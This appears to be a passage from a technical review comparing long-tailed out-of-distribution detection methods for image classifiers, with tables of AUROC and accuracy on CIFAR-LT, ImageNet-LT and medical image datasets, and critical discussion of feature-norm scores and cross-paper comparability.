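PATT takes the approach most opposed to RNA's. In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, He, Peng and colleagues model each class as a cluster of directions on a sphere, which they expect to reduce bias between classes. Their contrastive loss uses a formula to compare each image with infinitely many hypothetical examples from these clusters without sampling any. At test time, PATT multiplies each feature by a weight between 0 and 2 that favours features important to tail classes, then calculates the energy.

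### RNA against its rivals

Shin and Chung trained a ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT. The table gives AUROC and classification accuracy in per cent, averaged over six runs. Each method uses its own detection score. The fine-tuned networks had extra training on ID images to improve classification.

| Training | CIFAR10-LT, AUROC | Accuracy | CIFAR100-LT, AUROC | Accuracy | ImageNet-LT, AUROC | Accuracy |
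|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.68 | 72.65 | 61.39 | 40.61 | 54.22 | 41.69 |
| OE | 89.69 | 74.85 | 73.37 | 39.83 | 67.12 | 40.87 |
| PASCL | 91.00 | 75.86 | 73.14 | 40.01 | 68.17 | 40.94 |
| BEL | 92.49 | 76.30 | 77.66 | 40.87 | 64.90 | 40.54 |
| RNA | 92.90 | 78.73 | 75.06 | 44.80 | 75.55 | 47.81 |
| PASCL, fine-tuned | 88.03 | 76.48 | 73.59 | 43.44 | 61.83 | 44.97 |
| BEL, fine-tuned | 90.80 | 81.50 | 75.07 | 45.53 | 58.26 | 45.08 |

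On CIFAR10-LT, RNA beat BEL by only 0.4 points of AUROC, not much more than the standard deviation of RNA's runs (0.27). On CIFAR100-LT, BEL was 2.6 points better. RNA had a large lead only on ImageNet-LT, where it beat PASCL by 7.4 points. Even there, its FPR95 was 78.16%, so a detector set to catch 95% of OOD images would also reject more than three-quarters of in-distribution images.

Among the networks without fine-tuning, RNA was the most accurate classifier on all three datasets. Part of that advantage comes from LA, which the plain OE network lacks. On CIFAR10-LT, LA alone reached 77.30% accuracy, so LA accounts for more than half of RNA's lead over OE.

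Fine-tuning makes BEL more competitive with RNA. On CIFAR100-LT, the fine-tuned network matched RNA's AUROC and classified the rarest third of the classes much more accurately, at 31.22% against 19.84%. On CIFAR10-LT, its AUROC was 2.1 points lower than RNA's, but its accuracy on rare classes was 80.26%, against 66.90%. RNA avoided the trade-off between detection and classification most clearly on ImageNet-LT, where it beat both fine-tuned networks on both measures.

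RNA also affects how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR10-LT, the average gap between the two was 12.56 points with RNA and 17.56 with OE. RNA had the smallest gap on ImageNet-LT too, but on CIFAR100-LT its gap of 17.67 was slightly larger than OE's 16.53. OE probably did worse on CIFAR10-LT partly because it makes a network too unsure about rare classes. Mean confidence on those classes was 46.64% with OE and 77.76% with RNA.

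### Separating the training from the score

Shin and Chung also applied three scores to each network: maximum softmax probability, energy and the feature norm. The AUROCs are in per cent.

| Dataset | Training | Softmax | Energy | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | Cross-entropy | 72.68 | 72.77 | 70.98 |
| CIFAR10-LT | OE | 89.69 | 89.66 | 86.63 |
| CIFAR10-LT | PASCL | 91.00 | 91.09 | 81.18 |
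| CIFAR10-LT | BEL | 87.96 | 92.49 | 92.30 |
| CIFAR10-LT | RNA | 91.73 | 91.96 | 92.90 |
| CIFAR100-LT | Cross-entropy | 61.39 | 61.55 | 55.67 |
| CIFAR100-LT | OE | 73.37 | 72.98 | 71.81 |
| CIFAR100-LT | PASCL | 73.14 | 72.56 | 70.68 |
| CIFAR100-LT | BEL | 70.86 | 77.66 | 76.43 |
| CIFAR100-LT | RNA | 73.93 | 74.00 | 75.06 |
| ImageNet-LT | Cross-entropy | 54.22 | 54.07 | 56.73 |
| ImageNet-LT | OE | 67.12 | 67.77 | 77.99 |
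| ImageNet-LT | PASCL | 68.17 | 68.70 | 77.98 |
| ImageNet-LT | BEL | 59.53 | 64.90 | 75.37 |
| ImageNet-LT | RNA | 61.27 | 61.50 | 75.55 |

The norm is a weak score on networks trained with plain cross-entropy. It did worse than softmax on both CIFAR sets, and its 56.73% on ImageNet-LT is not far above guessing.

On ImageNet-LT, RNA's lead over its rivals comes from using the norm as the score. Replacing energy with the norm raised the AUROC of the OE network by 10.2 points and that of the PASCL network by 9.3, and both then beat RNA by 2.4 points. The norm's AUROC was 21 points higher with ordinary OE training than with cross-entropy training. Training with outliers is therefore necessary for the norm to work well here, but RNA's amplification loss is not. This agrees with the digit experiments of Dhamija and colleagues, in which a loss that only pushed outliers toward equal class probabilities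 produced most of the norm gap.

RNA still has a clear advantage in classification on ImageNet-LT. Its accuracy on the rarest classes was 28.67%, compared with 10.11% for OE and 10.59% for PASCL. LA is meant to improve these classes, but Shin and Chung do not report ImageNet-LT results for a network trained with LA and OE and scored by the norm. Without that control, it isn't clear how much of the advantage depends on amplification.

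On CIFAR10-LT, by contrast, most of the gain comes from training. The RNA network reached 91.73% with an ordinary softmax score, better than OE or PASCL with their softmax scores, and switching to the norm added only 1.2 points. The norm was also the best score for RNA on CIFAR100-LT, but BEL did better than RNA with either energy or the norm.

BEL's energy and norm results are close on both CIFAR sets, probably because its training makes outlier logits small, which tends to shorten the feature vectors too. PASCL's norm result was almost ten points below its softmax result on CIFAR10-LT, so a network can learn to distinguish OOD images without the difference appearing in the norm.

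### From balanced classes to extreme imbalance

Shin and Chung varied the imbalance ratio from 1 (equal class sizes) up to 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and up to 100 on CIFAR-100. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | OE | PASCL | RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 96.78 | 96.67 | 97.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.32 | 94.68 | 95.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 91.35 | 92.25 | 93.87 |
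| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 89.69 | 91.00 | 92.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 82.98 | 86.62 | 88.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 84.56 | 84.64 | 81.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 78.57 | 78.59 | 78.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 74.72 | 75.02 | 75.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 73.37 | 73.14 | 74.33 |

RNA's AUROC fell more slowly than OE's as class imbalance increased. On CIFAR-10, RNA's lead grew from 0.3 points to 6.0. On CIFAR-100, it started 2.8 points behind and finished 1.0 ahead. (RNA's 74.33% at an imbalance ratio of 100 is slightly below the 75.06% in the main comparison.) This test did not include BEL, the strongest detector on CIFAR100-LT.

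The balanced results are a cleaner comparison of how RNA and OE use outliers, because LA has no effect when all classes have the same size: it adds the same constant to every logit. On balanced data, RNA had almost no advantage over OE on CIFAR-10 and was clearly worse on CIFAR-100, so its loss is not a generally better replacement for OE.

RNA was the most accurate classifier at every imbalance ratio, including on balanced CIFAR-100, where it reached 74.10% against 71.32% for OE. When a single network is used for both classification and detection, RNA's advantage over PASCL is larger than the published accuracies suggest because, at least at a ratio of 100, PASCL's accuracies were measured after fine-tuning and its AUROCs before it.

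### Near-OOD images

RNA does poorly when trained on CIFAR100-LT and tested with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Its AUROC was 58.04%, lower than both OE (62.44%) and an ordinary network with a softmax score (60.42%). CIFAR-10 shares no classes with CIFAR-100, but many of its objects resemble CIFAR-100 classes.

Shin and Chung give the example of a CIFAR-10 dog image shown to a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has no dog class. The image may activate features of foxes, raccoons, skunks, otters and beavers. Several logits are then high, so no single class gets a high probability, but the feature vector still has a large norm because it contains many familiar features.

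A network with two classes, fox and otter, shows the problem. Each class has one feature, and its logit equals that feature's value.

| Image | Features | Norm | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox (ID) | (5, 1) | 5.10 | 0.98 |
| Dog (near OOD) | (4, 4) | 5.66 | 0.50 |
| House number (far OOD) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The softmax score separates both OOD images from the fox. The norm separates the house number more clearly but ranks the dog as more familiar than the fox.

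Shin and Chung compared the two scores on CIFAR100-LT, with CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet as near OOD and the other four collections as far OOD:

| Training and score | Near OOD | Far OOD | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE, softmax | 65.48 | 77.32 | 73.37 |
| RNA, softmax | 64.81 | 78.49 | 73.93 |
| RNA, norm | 62.63 | 80.19 | 74.33 |

Replacing the norm with softmax improved near-OOD detection by 2.2 points and worsened far-OOD detection by 1.7 points. This fits the explanation, though it does not show that dogs in particular produce long vectors. The norm has the better average over all six collections partly because four of them are far OOD.

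BEL, which is not norm-based, also has this weakness and reached only 59.26% on the same CIFAR-10 images. The norm does better in some near-OOD tests. For example, RNA had the highest AUROC, 85.47%, with CIFAR10-LT as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set.

The ImageNet-LT result seems to conflict with this weakness, because the OOD images there also show objects from other ImageNet classes. The choice of outliers may explain the difference. On ImageNet-LT, the auxiliary outliers and the OOD test images come from different classes in the full ImageNet collection. Shin and Chung attribute the failure on CIFAR100-LT to OOD images that resemble the training classes more than they resemble the outliers. If they are right, a norm score needs auxiliary outliers similar to the OOD images that appear in use.

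### Newer methods and pretrained networks

*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses an outlier class with two contrastive losses, much as COCL does, but makes two changes. The temperature, which controls how strongly these losses pull images together or push them apart, falls during training and falls further for larger classes. The method also sorts the outliers by whether the network takes them for head classes, tail classes or neither. It trains on a mixture of all three groups at first and only on the ambiguous outliers in the last quarter of training. The score is the probability of the outlier class, so the norm has no direct role.

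Udayangani and colleagues start from an existing network trained on a large image collection. They connect each image to its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. A graph network then combines the features of connected images. The detector uses the maximum softmax probability.

The table compares their published results with RNA's. The third row is a simpler baseline from Udayangani and colleagues, who fine-tuned a pretrained network and scored inputs by its softmax output.

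| Method | CIFAR10-LT, AUROC | Accuracy | CIFAR100-LT, AUROC | Accuracy | ImageNet-LT, AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA | 92.90 | 78.73 | 75.06 | 44.80 | 75.55 | 47.81 |
| Refined separate class learning | 93.46 | 79.14 | 76.11 | 42.81 | 78.90 | 46.19 |
| Pretrained network, softmax | 94.10 | 85.66 | 79.04 | 56.02 | 72.27 | 48.79 |
| Inter-sample graph | 97.43 | 89.74 | 85.09 | 62.97 | 74.76 | 51.57 |

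Refined separate class learning had a higher AUROC than RNA on all three datasets but lower accuracy on two. On ImageNet-LT, its AUROC was less than one percentage point above the 77.99% that Shin and Chung obtained by applying the norm to an OE network.

On the CIFAR sets, pretraining mattered more than the choice between these two methods. A pretrained network with the oldest standard score did better than RNA on both sets, and classified CIFAR100-LT images 11 points more accurately. Pretraining gives the network general features that it could not learn from a handful of tail-class images.

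The graph helped only when the starting features were good. On CIFAR10-LT, adding it to a network trained from scratch lowered the AUROC from 89.77% to 84.25%, while adding it to a pretrained one raised the AUROC from 91.37% to 96.33%. Udayangani and colleagues also build a graph from the ID and OOD test images, so an image's score can depend on which other images are in the test set, and a detector that receives images one at a time would not have that information.

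In their experiments, updating the pretrained network's batch normalisation statistics on the ID images and outliers together raised the AUROC on CIFAR100-LT from 72.17% to 78.01%, before they added the graph. This supports an idea behind RNA, which also uses outliers in batch normalisation, though for a different purpose.

### Medical images

Anudeep and Sundaresan tested long-tailed detectors on retinal photographs, skin lesions and colon tissue, with an imbalance ratio of 50. Their method, MARVEL, normalises the feature vector. Three classifiers then use the same features with different strengths of LA, so that one favours head classes, one treats classes evenly and one favours tail classes. A fourth classifier only separates ID images from outliers. The detection score averages this classifier's outlier probability with the outlier-class probability from the other three.

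All the methods started from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18. The OOD tests included classes withheld from training, corrupted images, other kinds of medical images, and everyday photographs. The table gives AUROCs (%) for all the tests together and for the withheld classes alone.

| Method | Retina, all | Retina, withheld | Skin, all | Skin, withheld | Colon, all | Colon, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
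| OE | 70.77 | 53.60 | 67.87 | 44.81 | 72.44 | 61.02 |
| PASCL | 79.09 | 54.83 | 80.94 | 44.69 | 81.60 | 53.58 |
| EAT | 72.19 | 58.67 | 79.32 | 47.81 | 83.10 | 62.49 |
| PATT | 75.61 | 50.05 | 66.09 | 53.35 | 71.19 | 55.81 |
| COCL | 87.38 | 53.23 | 82.31 | 49.18 | 82.19 | 52.39 |
| MARVEL | 91.09 | 59.85 | 87.23 | 54.04 | 90.49 | 69.18 |

MARVEL had the best average on every dataset, but no method detected withheld classes well. On skin lesions, even MARVEL performed close to chance. This is a serious limitation for a clinic, where an unfamiliar disease may look much like a known one.

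The averages look better because some of the other tests were easy. MARVEL scored almost 100% on everyday photographs, but its auxiliary outliers, from ImageNet, were also everyday photographs. The paper's summary also overstates one gain. It reports a 36.9-point reduction in FPR95 (here, the share of OOD images that the detector accepts) on colon tissue, but that reduction is relative to EAT. The reduction is 15.6 points relative to COCL, which had a lower FPR95 than EAT.

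Removing the norm explains little of MARVEL's success. Replacing an ordinary linear classifier with a cosine classifier, which ignores the norm, changed AUROC by +0.8 points on retinal images, −0.6 on skin lesions and +1.3 on colon tissue. MARVEL's more flexible classifier, which also uses normalised features, raised AUROC over the linear classifier by 13.1, 12.6 and 3.5 points respectively.

### Comparing results across papers

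The three newer studies do not include RNA as a baseline, so they provide no independent check on its results. Comparing published numbers is a poor substitute, because the same method can perform very differently in different papers. These are AUROCs on ImageNet-LT:

| Method | Shin and Chung | Feng and colleagues | Udayangani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 67.12 | 68.36 | 66.33 |
| PASCL | 68.17 | 68.63 | 68.00 |
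| EnergyOE | 63.38 | 75.57 | 65.33 |
| COCL | – | 72.10 | 69.93 |
| The study's own method | 75.55 | 78.90 | 74.76 |

The papers' results for OE and PASCL agree well, but those for EnergyOE differ by 12 points. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, EnergyOE detected OOD images as well as RNA did in Shin and Chung's, though its accuracy was only 35.67%. Differences of one or two points between papers therefore mean little.

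The choice of auxiliary outliers also affects the gap between RNA and OE. When Shin and Chung switched to ImageNet-RC as the auxiliary set for CIFAR10-LT, OE's AUROC rose from 89.69% to 92.29% while RNA's hardly changed, which cut RNA's lead from 3.2 points to 0.2. RNA still had a lower FPR95 (23.61% against 28.16%), and its accuracy was still four points higher.

FPR95 is harder to compare than AUROC because papers define it differently. Shin and Chung, like Feng and colleagues, count rejected ID images. Udayangani and colleagues define it as the share of accepted OOD images, but their CIFAR10-LT figures for OE and PASCL are identical to those in the EAT paper. That paper follows the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, which counts rejected ID images. Either Udayangani and colleagues' stated definition is wrong or their table mixes two measures, so the graph method's 10.60% on CIFAR10-LT should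 not be compared with RNA's 29.18%.

All of these comparisons use ResNets, and the CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide. They provide little evidence about transformers, some of which produce longer feature vectors for OOD images than for ID images. Shin and Chung fine-tuned already trained networks with RNA, but those networks had learned from the same long-tailed data. A useful next test would apply the norm score to the pretrained networks of Udayangani and colleagues. This would require no retraining and would show whether the norm still improves detection once the tail classes have better features.
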